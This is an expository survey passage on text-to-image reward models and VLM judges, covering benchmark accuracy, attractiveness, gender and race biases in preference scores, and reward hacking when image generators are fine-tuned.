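UnifiedReward and VQAScore both use Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which scores 50.4% when prompted as an ordinary judge. UnifiedReward scores 9.4 points higher, which Hu and colleagues attribute to preference training. But VQAScore scores 7.9 points higher without any preference training, so most of the improvement seems to be available just from querying the network in a better way. The remaining 1.5-point difference between the two scorers is within sampling error.

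Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, suggest why the votes might add so little. They gave each scorer one picture and two captions, only one of them correct, so the picture's beauty couldn't affect the choice. On questions about where objects are, CLIP, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 all scored between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. HPSv3 scored 85.9%, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had no preference training, scored 97.0%. On ImageReward's votes, HPSv3 did better, scoring 66.8% to Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 56.6%.

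In an ordinary preference pair, the two pictures differ in looks as well as in how well they match the prompt. Su and colleagues argue that training can therefore raise a model's accuracy by teaching it to favor better-looking pictures, while its ability to interpret pictures declines. Their comparison is flawed because they treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the base of HPSv3, whereas Ma, Shui and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B. But Su and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained a smaller model on ImageReward's votes. Adding pairs with the same picture but different prompts made the model better at both interpreting pictures and predicting votes. This is good evidence for the explanation that a single vote mixes several qualities.

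PickScore, a reward model trained on preference votes, agreed with human ratings better than two earlier VLM judges did. For *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson collected ratings of pictures from 14 open generators. PickScore's correlation with the overall human ratings was 0.50, compared with 0.46 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The VLM judges that have a large lead on Multimodal RewardBench 2 are later models.

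Parthasarathy and colleagues also tested VLMs on computer-rendered human bodies, half of them with joints in impossible positions. People easily told the two kinds apart, but the VLMs did considerably worse. So a VLM judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still miss the same kind of local fault as reward models do.

### MJ-Bench: pairs with a known fault

The right answers in Multimodal RewardBench 2 are human preferences, so a scorer's mistake could be a matter of taste. *MJ-Bench* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs in which one picture is worse for a reason that people have verified. The preprint, *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024), describes how the pairs were made. For image quality, software located a face, hand, limb or torso in a good picture, and an inpainting model redrew that region in distorted form. Other pairs consisted of a sharp picture and a blurred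 copy. For one part of the safety test, a language model removed the most toxic words from a prompt, and a generator made one picture from the original prompt and one from the edited version.

CLIP picked the undamaged picture in 68.4% of the quality pairs it didn't score as ties, and in 34.4% when ties counted as errors. Evidently, a fault can be hard to detect even when a pair has a right answer.

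In Chen and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o did best on average, and VLMs judged more accurately and consistently in words than in numbers. Small scoring models beat the open VLMs of the time on image quality and match to the prompt, while the VLMs were better on safety and bias. The order has changed on at least one current test, Multimodal RewardBench 2, where the open Qwen3-VL-32B beats every reward model that Hu and colleagues tested on the text-to-image task.

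MJ-Bench includes a check that Multimodal RewardBench 2 lacks. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on feedback from several judges and had people rank the results. The human rankings matched the benchmark's with slight differences.

### Newer scores

The scores in the table above cover models released up to November 2025. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) have since tested newer VLM judges and trained their own nine-billion-parameter reward model. RubricRM reads the prompt and both pictures, then writes a rubric, a list of criteria with weights that add up to 1. It grades each picture from 0 to 4 on every criterion and sums the weighted grades. If the weights are 0.5 for the number of objects, 0.3 for realism and 0.2 for style, a picture with grades of 4, 2 and 3 scores 3.2 and beats one with grades of 2, 4 and 4, which scores 3.0.

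In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) also have a model write its criteria first, but their Thinking Reward Model grades each picture without seeing the other. *VIEScore2* (2026) reports a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-terra, which also graded pictures one at a time.

| Scorer | Pictures shown | Accuracy | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | together | 74.4% | Kan and colleagues |
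| Qwen3.5-397B | together | 72.7% | Kan and colleagues |
| RubricRM, 9B | together | 72.0% | Kan and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | together | 70.8% | Kan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | together | 67.5% | Kan and colleagues |
| Thinking Reward Model, 9B | one at a time, ties left out | 67.9% | Bai and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6-terra | one at a time, ties count as half | 61.4% | *VIEScore2* |

The figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro may not be a new measurement, since both it and the model's image-editing score match Hu and colleagues' scores for Gemini 3 Pro to the decimal. These results don't include the newest models from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, so the best judge available in December 2026 could be more accurate than any in the table.

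The method accounts for much of GPT-5.6-terra's low score. The model gave both pictures the same score in 285 pairs, and the software couldn't read its answer in another 59. Each of these pairs counts as half right. On the other 656 pairs, its accuracy is about 67%.

*AlphaGRPO* (2026) gives an example of how such ties arise. The prompt asked for a tree that partially hides a bench, and only one of the two pictures showed this. A Qwen3-VL model that graded each picture as a whole gave both a score of 0.848. To avoid this, the paper asks the model directly whether the tree hides part of the bench.

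Training methods such as Flow-GRPO need a score for every picture and can't learn from a tie. A judge's accuracy in side-by-side comparisons can overstate how useful it would be for training. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B gets 66.3% in Kan and colleagues' side-by-side test, but 59.4% when Bai and colleagues have it grade pictures one at a time, even with ties excluded.

RubricRM beats HPSv3 by 11.8 points. Roughly half of that lead comes from its newer base network, Qwen3.5-9B, which beats HPSv3 by 6.1 points without RubricRM's training. The rest comes from that training, in which RubricRM learned to imitate rubrics and grades that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote to fit choices people had already made, then went through a round of reinforcement learning. Some of the training data comes from EvalMuse, which also supplied the prompts for 390 of the benchmark's 1,000 text-to-image pairs. Hu and colleagues used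 only test splits to build the benchmark, which limits the overlap, but familiarity with that style of prompt may still help RubricRM.

Preference training doesn't always improve a judge. A version of UnifiedReward built on Qwen3.5-9B scores 57.9%, 8.4 points lower than Qwen3.5-9B without that training. The decay that Su and colleagues describe could explain this. Another possibility is that the original model does better because it writes out its reasoning before answering, since a version of UnifiedReward that also does so scores 65.5%.

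### Two pictures from the same generator

In 57.4% of the benchmark's pairs, both outputs come from the same generator. These pairs are harder for every leading judge on the text-to-image task. Qwen3-VL-32B scores 71.0% when the generators differ and 59.1% when they are the same, a gap of 11.9 points. Gemini 3 Pro drops from 79.7% to 70.4%, and GPT-5 from 75.6% to 66.8%. On the task that mixes text and pictures, GPT-5's gap is 12.7 points.

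Hu and colleagues attribute the gap between pairs from different generators and pairs from the same generator to differences in capability. If one generator renders text well and the other garbles it, the better picture is often obvious. A judge that recognized the generators' styles could also do better than chance without checking the details, because people preferred GPT-Image-1's picture in 60.4% of its comparisons and FLUX's in only 36.8%. Two pictures from one generator share a style and a typical level of quality. They differ because they started from different noise, and the choice between them may depend on one misplaced object or a badly drawn hand.

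People may also find these pairs harder, as the agreement rates in HPDv2 suggest. But Hu and colleagues kept only pairs with a fairly clear human preference, so disagreement among people probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Methods such as Flow-GRPO compare pictures only within a group from one generator, and these are harder to rank than pictures from different generators. Qwen3-VL-32B beats the 50% accuracy of random guessing by 21 points on pairs from different generators but by only 9 on pairs from the same one. Training can still make progress with a judge this weak if its errors are random, because they mostly cancel over thousands of groups. But if the errors consistently favor some feature, such as saturated color, the generator learns to produce that feature.

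Hu and colleagues report separate accuracies for same-generator and different-generator pairs only for the five best judges in each task, so ImageReward's gap is unknown. If it were ten points, ImageReward's overall accuracy of 54.0% would mean about 60% on pairs from different generators and 50% on pairs from the same one. Since 50% is chance, it would be useless for comparing one generator's pictures on prompts like these.

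### From best-of-eight to training

Hu and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts usefulness by running best-of-N selection. For a stronger and a weaker generator on each of the four tasks, seven VLM judges each picked the best of eight outputs in a knockout tournament. The researchers scored the winning outputs with the metric of a separate benchmark. With GPT-5 as the judge, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench, a test of complex prompts, rose from 73% to 79%. Across the seven judges, the correlation between benchmark accuracy and the score of the selected outputs was above 0.8 for every task and generator.

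A correlation over seven points is imprecise. If the observed value is 0.8, the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.97. The same pattern holds in all eight combinations of task and generator, which makes a coincidence less likely, but the same judges appear repeatedly, so the eight results aren't independent.

The result is also weak evidence of how the judge would perform in sustained training. In best-of-eight selection, the judge scores only pictures that the generator already makes. The KL divergence between the selected pictures and the generator's normal output is at most ln 8 − 7/8, or about 1.2. Over thousands of updates, reinforcement learning can move the generator much further, to pictures unlike any in the benchmark. A judge that judges 74% of the benchmark's pairs correctly might still give its highest score to a strange picture that no current generator produces, and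 a test on a fixed set of pairs can't reveal that.

Higher accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench 2 may not make a reward model better for training. Bai and colleagues trained the same image-editing model against two reward models, their own with nine billion parameters and EditScore with 72 billion. Their reward model was more accurate on the benchmark's editing pairs, at 58.2% to 53.3%, but the two trained editors performed almost identically. They scored 4.52 and 4.51 on one editing benchmark and differed by at most 0.03 on the two language versions of another. This is a single comparison, and the scores came from automated metrics, which could have missed a difference that people would notice.

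### How far behind are the judges?

The way Hu and colleagues selected the pairs widens the gap between people, at 95.3%, and Gemini 3 Pro, at 74.4%. The first filter removes pairs on which the judges nearly all agree, which lowers the judges' accuracy. The second removes pairs on which people disagree or have no clear preference, which raises human agreement. If the pairs removed by the first filter made up half of an ordinary sample and Gemini 3 Pro got 98% of them right, its accuracy on the whole sample would be about 86%. Human agreement is also lower on ordinary pairs, between 65% and 78% in ImageReward and HPDv2.

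The 95.3% is also a generous estimate of how well another person would do, because it measures agreement among the same three annotators whose ratings decided which pairs to keep. If three people chose at random and the researchers kept only the unanimous pairs, agreement on those pairs would be 100%, but a fourth person would match them only half the time. Real annotators are far from random, but a new one would probably still score somewhat below 95%.

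A model can't outscore people on a benchmark that treats their own preferences as the correct answers, but it may when the questions are about faults in the images. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate overall than the study's human participants at assessing AI-generated images.

For text, the nearest counterpart is RewardBench 2, which Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025. The leading models at the time got roughly three quarters of it right, but that score isn't directly comparable to Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4%. Most RewardBench 2 questions offer one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%, and a scorer must rank the right answer above all three wrong ones. If it fails on a quarter of these questions, its accuracy on individual pairs could range from 75%, if all three wrong answers beat the right one in every failure,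 to about 92%, if only one does. The material also differs, since much of RewardBench 2 tests mathematics, facts and precise instructions.

Multimodal RewardBench 2 contains a closer comparison, because its reasoning task includes pairs of text-only answers to questions about images. GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-32B both judged written reasoning more accurately than generated images. GPT-5 chose correctly in 83.8% of a subset of the text-only pairs and 70.5% of the text-to-image pairs, while Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 69.9% and 64.1%. However, the reasoning questions have known answers, and Hu and colleagues describe filtering out easy pairs only for the other three tasks, so some of the difference comes from how they chose the pairs.

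## Facial attractiveness, gender and race in image reward scores

Benchmarks such as Multimodal RewardBench 2 count a scorer as correct when it agrees with people. If people's choices depend partly on something other than picture quality, a scorer can have the same bias and still have high accuracy. Mannering and colleagues looked for such a bias in a 2026 study of faces. Psychologists have long documented a halo effect, in which people assume that someone attractive is also kind, intelligent or successful.

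### Ranking real photographs as if they were generated

The 47 participants each ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described the faces as AI-generated, but two in each set were photographs from CelebA-HQ, a standard collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants received the "fidelity" instruction and others the "aesthetic" one. Participants then rated each face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

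A ranking of generated faces can't separate attractiveness from fidelity, because a generator that draws people more accurately may also draw more attractive ones. Mixing in real faces doesn't solve this, since participants in the memory experiment *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces* judged the generated faces more attractive than the real ones. Mannering and colleagues therefore compared only the two real photographs in each set. Neither photograph has a generator's faults, such as misshapen irises or odd teeth, so someone ranking by fidelity has little reason to favor the more attractive person.

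Participants still tended to rank the photograph they found more attractive higher, under both the "fidelity" instruction (p = 0.0018) and the "aesthetic" instruction (p = 0.0006), with a stronger effect under the latter. Trustworthiness had a weaker link with rank, and familiarity had no significant link. These p-values indicate that chance is an unlikely explanation, but they don't measure the size of the effect.

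The comparison has two weak points. Photographs can differ in lighting and sharpness, although CelebA-HQ labels none of the ones used as blurry. Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so someone who had just ranked a face first may have rated it higher to be consistent.

Participants given the "fidelity" instruction may also have been trying to follow it, using attractiveness as a clue to realism. Mannering and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people guessed which of two real faces was AI-generated and tended to judge the more attractive one to be real.

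To see how this could affect a public leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate Elo contests between real photographs and generated faces. When the generated faces were more attractive (average rating 67.9) than the photographs (34.1), they led by about 124 points over 10,000 simulations, which corresponds to winning 67% of comparisons. When the photographs were more attractive (63.5) than the generated faces (53.7), the photographs led by only 12 points. The attractiveness gap was much smaller in the second case, so the two leads aren't directly comparable. A straight line through the two results would put generated faces about 19 points ahead at equal attractiveness, so most of the 124-point lead seems to come from attractiveness.

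The simulation exaggerates the danger to a real leaderboard because many prompts there don't involve faces. It also picks the teams using the same ratings that the earlier ranking may have influenced. Mannering and colleagues present it as a constructed case that shows a vulnerability.

### Editing one facial attribute at a time

If votes favor attractive faces, a reward model trained on them should too. Mannering and colleagues tested this with a diffusion autoencoder, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers and back. Shifting the list in a particular direction changes one attribute of the face, such as hair color. They edited each of the 40 attributes labeled in CelebA-HQ, including "attractive", in 100 portraits at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 pictures. They then scored every picture with the caption "a photo of a face" and calculated how strongly the score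 rose or fell with the strength of each edit.

| Scorer | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | attractive | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION predictor (control) | blond hair (0.37) | not in its top five |
| CLIP (control) | heavy makeup (−0.33) | not in its top five |

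HPSv2.1 is a later version of HPSv2 with unreleased training data. MPS is a preference model designed to score aesthetics, detail and fit with the prompt separately. A correlation of 0.68 means the strength of the "attractive" edit accounts for about 46% of the variation in HPSv2.1's scores across those edited pictures.

The last two rows are meant to show scores without preference training. CLIP tends to give lower scores to faces with makeup and lipstick and higher scores to male faces, but its scores have no comparable link with attractiveness. Since PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started as CLIP models, their higher scores for attractive faces probably came from the votes.

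The LAION predictor is a weaker control than Mannering and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a model without human preference data, but *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that its training scores came from members of a photography contest website and small groups of AI enthusiasts. About 60% of its training images came from the contests, where members voted on how good a photograph was for a given theme. The predictor therefore shows that training on human ratings does not always produce a strong preference for attractive faces.

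An edit toward "attractive" could also remove blemishes that the autoencoder introduced, or change the lighting. Mannering and colleagues therefore scored unedited photographs with HPSv3, which was trained partly on real photographs. Its scores correlated with attractiveness labels at 0.35 in each of two photograph collections, accounting for about 12% of the variation. This link is weaker, but side effects of editing can't explain it. In a regression on all the CelebA-HQ attributes, "attractive" was the best predictor of the score by a wide margin.

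More detailed captions tended to weaken the link between attractiveness and reward score for the edited pictures, and removed it for ImageReward. ImageReward's annotators graded each picture before ranking, which may have drawn their attention away from looks. But ImageReward also uses a different encoder, BLIP, so the annotation instructions may not be the reason.

### Optimizing the starting noise

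A correlation doesn't show what happens when images are optimized for the score. One way to find out is to keep the generator's weights fixed and change only its random starting noise. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fast version of this. It uses a generator that turns noise into a picture in one denoising step, so the reward's gradient passes back through only that step. Earlier methods passed the gradient through many steps and took 10 to 40 minutes per picture, while ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds.

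The procedure starts with random noise ε, generates a picture, scores it, and calculates how each number in the noise should change to raise the score. It changes the noise slightly in that direction and repeats this up to about 50 times. The quantity it maximizes is

K(ε) + λ × reward(picture, prompt)

where λ sets the weight of the reward and K keeps the noise plausible:

K(ε) = (d − 1) log ‖ε‖ − ‖ε‖² / 2

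Here d is the number of values in the noise and ‖ε‖ is its length as a vector. K is largest when the length is √(d − 1), which is about 128 for 16,384 values. Nearly every random draw has a length close to this. K does not restrict the direction, so the search can find noise of ordinary length that random sampling would almost never produce.

Eyring and colleagues expected less reward hacking than with fine-tuning, because the generator is fixed and the noise stays close to what the generator was trained on. They also stop optimizing early and combine four scores, so that no single scorer's faults dominate. In their user studies, people preferred the results to pictures from SDXL, a popular generator, nearly twice as often as the reverse, so reward scores evidently contain useful information about quality.

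Mannering and colleagues ran ReNO with HPSv2.1 as the only reward and the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". They measured the results with a network trained to predict attractiveness from 0 to 1. For the generator PixArt-α, average attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 in 20 steps, while the HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348. The initial images followed the prompt, but optimizing for HPSv2.1 made the faces attractive, even though the score takes the prompt into account.

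Fine-tuning had a similar effect. When Mannering and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 against HPSv2.1 and a face generator against PickScore, the faces from both models became more attractive, younger and more often female as training went on. Training also removed some visible defects.

### Sexualized images and changes of race

In April 2026, Abdel Magid and colleagues at Princeton and Harvard used ReNO for a broader audit. They optimized one reward at a time for 100 steps, whereas Eyring and colleagues recommend combining rewards and stopping early. The audit therefore stress-tests each scorer and overstates the effects a careful user of ReNO would see.

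The test for sexualized content used prompts that named a gender, and some also named a race or an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. A classifier labeled each picture before and after optimization. With PickScore as the reward, the share labeled "not safe for work" rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male ones. That label includes the classifier's mildest category, so many of these pictures may not be explicit. But the proportion of exposed skin also rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, and the sample pictures show undressing and nudity that the prompts didn't request.

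PickScore had the largest effect of all the rewards tested. This fits how its votes were collected, from app users who clicked whatever they liked. ImageReward's annotators were told to mark down pornographic pictures, yet optimizing its score also raised the rate more for women than for men with one of the three generators.

The test of race used prompts that did not specify race, such as "photo of a doctor working in a hospital". Generators seldom produce, say, a Black woman from such prompts, so Abdel Magid and colleagues first searched for starting noise that did. They then optimized that noise for the reward. After optimization for either ImageReward or HPS, the classifier labeled more than 80% of initially Black subjects as White. Across all non-White groups, the share that changed to White was 76% for ImageReward, 89% for HPS and 36% for CLIP.

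Noise found by a special search might be fragile, so that any disturbance makes the generator revert to the people it usually draws. Abdel Magid and colleagues partly addressed this concern by minimizing the reward instead of maximizing it. Non-White subjects then mostly stayed non-White, so the direction of the reward matters.

These percentages all depend on automatic classifiers. To assign race and gender, the researchers averaged CLIP's features for each group over portraits of people who had reported their own identity, then gave each generated picture the label of the closest average. A change in lighting or style could move a picture closer to another group's average without changing how a viewer would see the person. HPS and the classifier are both based on versions of CLIP, so they may share its errors. The sample pictures do show people visibly changing race, but the 80% figure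 is based on CLIP's labels.

The audit also scored sets of existing pictures that differ mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average and Asian subjects lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "dishonest". For prompts naming a job, the scorers' preference for male or female faces tended to follow the share of women who do that job in the United States.

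### Requests for ugly pictures

Beauty can also override the prompt in pictures that have nothing to do with faces. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to request features that preference datasets treat as flaws, such as poor lighting, smudged detail or a gloomy mood. They generated a picture from each version of a caption, then asked which picture fitted the rewritten version better. They took the correct answers from a large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed closely with people's.

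When the prompt deliberately asked for an unattractive picture, HPSv3, the newest of these preference models, chose correctly only 38% of the time. HPSv2.1 chose correctly 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%, but CLIP did better than any of them, at 91%. HPSv3 also struggled when the prompt described an angry face, giving the angry face the higher score in only 19% of pairs made by editing a happy face into an angry one.

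Established art also scores low. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86 on HPSv3, lower than the scores of most modern image generators. Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while polished AI pictures typically get between 10 and 15. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* reports that the LAION predictor gave none of 4,968 abstract paintings a score of 6 or more. The predictor gave 6.5 or higher to 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, a painter of realistic Paris street scenes, but to only one of 762 by Picasso.

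Guo and colleagues think the models do what their developers built them to do, which is to find pictures that most people like. They attribute the problem to letting that goal override what a user requests, not to a technical failure.

### Faithful learning or failed measurement

The same argument could apply to faces, in which case reward models accurately learned what people chose, including the halo effect. The strongest evidence is in *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which traced gender preferences from votes to scores. It examined pairs in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman doing the same kind of activity. In HPDv2, people favored the man for 18 of 26 activities, and in Pick-a-Pic they favored the woman for 11 of 18. The models trained on these votes leaned the same way, HPSv2 strongly toward men and PickScore slightly toward women.

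Cai and colleagues then built 2.94 million pairs that differed in gender. They trained one reward model with the man always labeled the winner and another with the labels reversed, and the two models' scores leaned in opposite directions. A video generator that had drawn men about 90% of the time drew them 98% of the time after training against the first model and 65% after training against the second. Real votes are far less consistent than these artificial labels, but the experiment shows that a bias in the data can pass through the reward model into the generator.

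Even in the "unattractive face" case, HPSv2.1 may have correctly learned the preferences its annotators were told to apply. HPDv2's instructions put an image's looks ahead of its match to the prompt, and a scorer that learned this rule would do the same. This explanation assumes that HPSv2.1's votes, which are unreleased, followed similar instructions.

The other reading is that the scorers fail to measure quality, regardless of how people vote. In an example from Mannering and colleagues, four preference models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, with misshapen irises and overly smooth skin, higher than a clean but unattractive one from GPT-Image-2, a generator released in 2026. These scores mislead someone who wants a well-made picture, even if many voters would have chosen the same face.

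Votes also explain the results on race less well than those on gender. People voting in HPDv2 favored pictures of White people, but in Cai and colleagues' tests HPSv2 gave such pictures slightly lower scores, contrary to the audit. The two studies scored different pictures, so either result may depend on the choice of pictures. VQAScore, which uses no preference votes, also ranked White subjects highest for flattering prompts and lower for unflattering ones. Some of the bias therefore probably comes from the networks' original training on internet data.

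The evidence on attractiveness best fits faithful learning, while the effect of race seems to come from both the votes and the encoder. In both cases, a small average advantage for one group can end up changing most of the pictures, because optimization continues for as long as the score rises. The size of the final shift therefore doesn't measure the strength of the original preference.

### Changing the score or the votes

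Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the bias from finished scores. They predict a face's attractiveness A and replace the score S with

corrected score = S + β₀A + β₁

The correction uses the values of β₀ and β₁ that make the corrected score carry as little information about attractiveness as possible while staying close to the original. It was fitted on 1,000 pictures from each generator and tested on 9,000 others. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09. Across four scorers and five generators, no correlation was above 0.11 afterward. But the test used the same attractiveness predictor as the correction, and a generator trained against the corrected score could learn to exploit that predictor's mistakes.

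If the scorers accurately learned voters' preferences, more votes of the same kind will reproduce the bias, and accuracy on held-out votes won't reveal it. Developers would have to change the question or who answers it. Asking about fidelity instead of aesthetic preference helps somewhat, and grading specific qualities before ranking may help more. Guo and colleagues also object to HPSv3's vote filtering because it discards the choices of people with unusual tastes.

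Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, kept those differences. They collected about 70,000 ratings, with 15 people rating each picture, and trained a reward model that takes the individual user into account. For users absent from its training data, the model correctly predicted which of two pictures a person had rated higher in 66.3% of cases, a small gain over HPSv3's 64.3%. Because the ratings came from a single slider for aesthetic quality, the model's personalized score can still reward attractive faces over well-made ones.

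If the problem is that reward models fail to measure quality, their training data needs pairs in which the less attractive image is the better one. One pair could show a plain face without defects and an attractive face with a damaged eye. Another could show a blurred picture and a sharp one for a prompt that requests a blurred photograph. The labels would be based on how each pair was made, as in MJ-Bench, rather than on which picture people liked.

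## Reward hacking when image generators are fine-tuned

Reports of hacked image rewards go back to 2023. Black and colleagues rewarded a generator for pictures that compress badly, and after enough training it produced only noise. In another experiment, they prompted the generator for a certain number of animals and used LLaVA, an open vision-language model, to check the pictures. The generator began adding text that LLaVA read as the requested number, so a picture could get a high reward even with the wrong number of animals.

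When Clark and colleagues' generator collapsed into near-identical images, they blamed flaws in the reward. They found the collapse somewhat useful because it exposes gaps between what developers want and what the reward measures. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) rejects this explanation and proves that the collapse follows from maximizing the average reward. Suppose one picture of a dog gets a reward of 1.3 and all others get less. A generator that maximizes the average reward will then draw that picture every time, even if the reward matches human taste perfectly.

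The two accounts explain different failures. Generated pictures can lose variety even when the reward has no flaws. But when training produces bad pictures with high scores, the reward is at fault, because a flawless reward would never rank a bad picture above a good one.

### One generator, four rewards

In January 2026, Hong and colleagues compared how different rewards fail. They trained Janus-Pro-1B, a one-billion-parameter generator, by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps per run, changing only the reward. One run used HPS, a preference model that mostly measures visual appeal. Another used Grounding DINO, an object detector that searches a picture for the objects named in the prompt. A third used ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether a picture matches its prompt. The last run combined HPS with the detector.

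Hong and colleagues tracked eight scores in every run, so each run had several held-out metrics. One of them was DeQA, the image-quality score from the Flow-GRPO experiments.

| Training reward | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Typical pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | HPS, LAION aesthetics | detector, ORM | vivid backgrounds, oversaturated colors |
| Grounding DINO | detector | HPS, LAION aesthetics, DeQA | simple scenes centered on the object |
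| ORM | ORM | HPS, LAION aesthetics, DeQA | simple scenes centered on the object |

PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no steady rise in any run. PickScore is the most informative of the three because, like HPS, it is a CLIP model fitted to human votes. If training on HPS had made the pictures more appealing in general, PickScore should have risen too. The scores in the HPS run began to collapse soon after step 1,200.

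Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier and more moderate gains, but the colors stayed oversaturated, apparently because HPS still dominated the training. A larger version of the generator with seven billion parameters showed similar trends.

Pictures from all four runs also had structural defects, which Hong and colleagues call artifacts. Tennis rackets had impossible shapes, people had duplicate limbs, and one human body merged with a bear's head.

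### Pairs with and without artifacts

To test whether scorers penalize such defects, Hong and colleagues assembled 202 pairs of pictures. The pictures in each pair were made for the same prompt, but people had labeled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. A scorer earned one point for giving the clean picture the higher score and half a point for a tie.

| Scorer | Correct | Tied | Wrong | Accuracy |
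|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetics | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42% |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51% |
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65% |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

Guessing on 202 pairs would give 50%, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. HPS and DeQA are therefore no better than guessing on this test, and the LAION predictor is probably worse. The pictures in a pair can differ in more than their artifacts, so the LAION predictor may have scored the flawed pictures higher because of something else, such as their colors.

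The detector and ORM failed in a different way, by giving both pictures the same score in more than 70% of pairs. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four. An object detector that finds a tennis racket can give the picture full marks even if the racket is bent, so training on that score does not push the generator to draw it straight.

ImageReward did best among the existing scorers. Its annotators were told to prioritize correctly shaped objects over a close match to the prompt, which may have helped. But HPDv2's annotators were also told to favor images with fewer distortions, and the model trained on their votes scored 53%, so instructions alone don't explain the difference.

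### A reward made from one question

ArtifactReward, in the last row of the table, is Hong and colleagues' own scorer. It prompts a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, to judge whether a picture contains artifacts. They used about 200 labeled pictures to adjust the wording of the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged.

The first version of the question was "Is there any artifacts in the image that look not realistic?" The software runs each candidate question on the labeled pictures and collects the mistakes. A language model reads a sample of these mistakes, explains what might have gone wrong, and writes new versions of the question. The software keeps the versions that make the correct labels most probable and repeats the process. One of the resulting questions mentions irregular lighting, object placement and blending errors, and includes an instruction to ignore deliberate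 artistic styles.

The reward is the probability of "no", rescaled so that "yes" and "no" add up to one:

ArtifactReward = p(no) / (p(yes) + p(no))

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.6 and "yes" 0.2, the reward is 0.75. As with VQAScore, using a probability makes ties rare. For the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", HPS scored the flawed picture higher than the clean one (0.299 vs. 0.280), while ArtifactReward scored the clean one higher (0.84 vs. 0.48).

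The 80% accuracy could be too high. Hong and colleagues describe no separate set of test pictures, so they may have tuned the question on some of the pictures they used to test it.

ArtifactReward's score did not rise meaningfully during training on any of the four original rewards. This supports the claim that those rewards don't suppress artifacts. It doesn't show that training on them causes artifacts, because Janus-Pro may have produced just as many before training.

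Hong and colleagues then added ArtifactReward to each training reward and tested the generators on WISE, a benchmark whose prompts require world knowledge. For example, a generator given a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should draw mooncakes. GPT-4o grades each picture for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The arrows in the table show the change from adding ArtifactReward.

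| Training reward | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.45 → 0.58 | 0.61 → 0.55 | 0.47 → 0.66 | 0.65 → 0.58 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.41 → 0.56 | 0.44 → 0.51 | 0.52 → 0.63 | 0.54 → 0.55 |
| ORM | 0.48 → 0.56 | 0.51 → 0.51 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.60 → 0.58 |
| HPS and detector | 0.48 → 0.58 | 0.60 → 0.52 | 0.57 → 0.65 | 0.68 → 0.59 |

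Adding ArtifactReward raised realism and the overall WISE score in every case. The WISE score gives consistency a weight of 0.7, realism 0.2 and aesthetics 0.1. When the training reward included HPS, adding ArtifactReward lowered aesthetic scores, though they stayed above those of the generators before fine-tuning. Hong and colleagues attribute the drop to less exaggerated color.

By GPT-4o's grades in the table, training on HPS alone helped the small generator overall, despite the garish colors. It improved realism and aesthetics and raised consistency from 0.24 to 0.30. For the larger generator, HPS raised the aesthetic score but lowered realism and consistency, and the overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451. That fits the strict definition of reward hacking, if GPT-4o's grades stand in for the true objective. The larger generator's pictures were more realistic before training, so there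 was more room for them to get worse.

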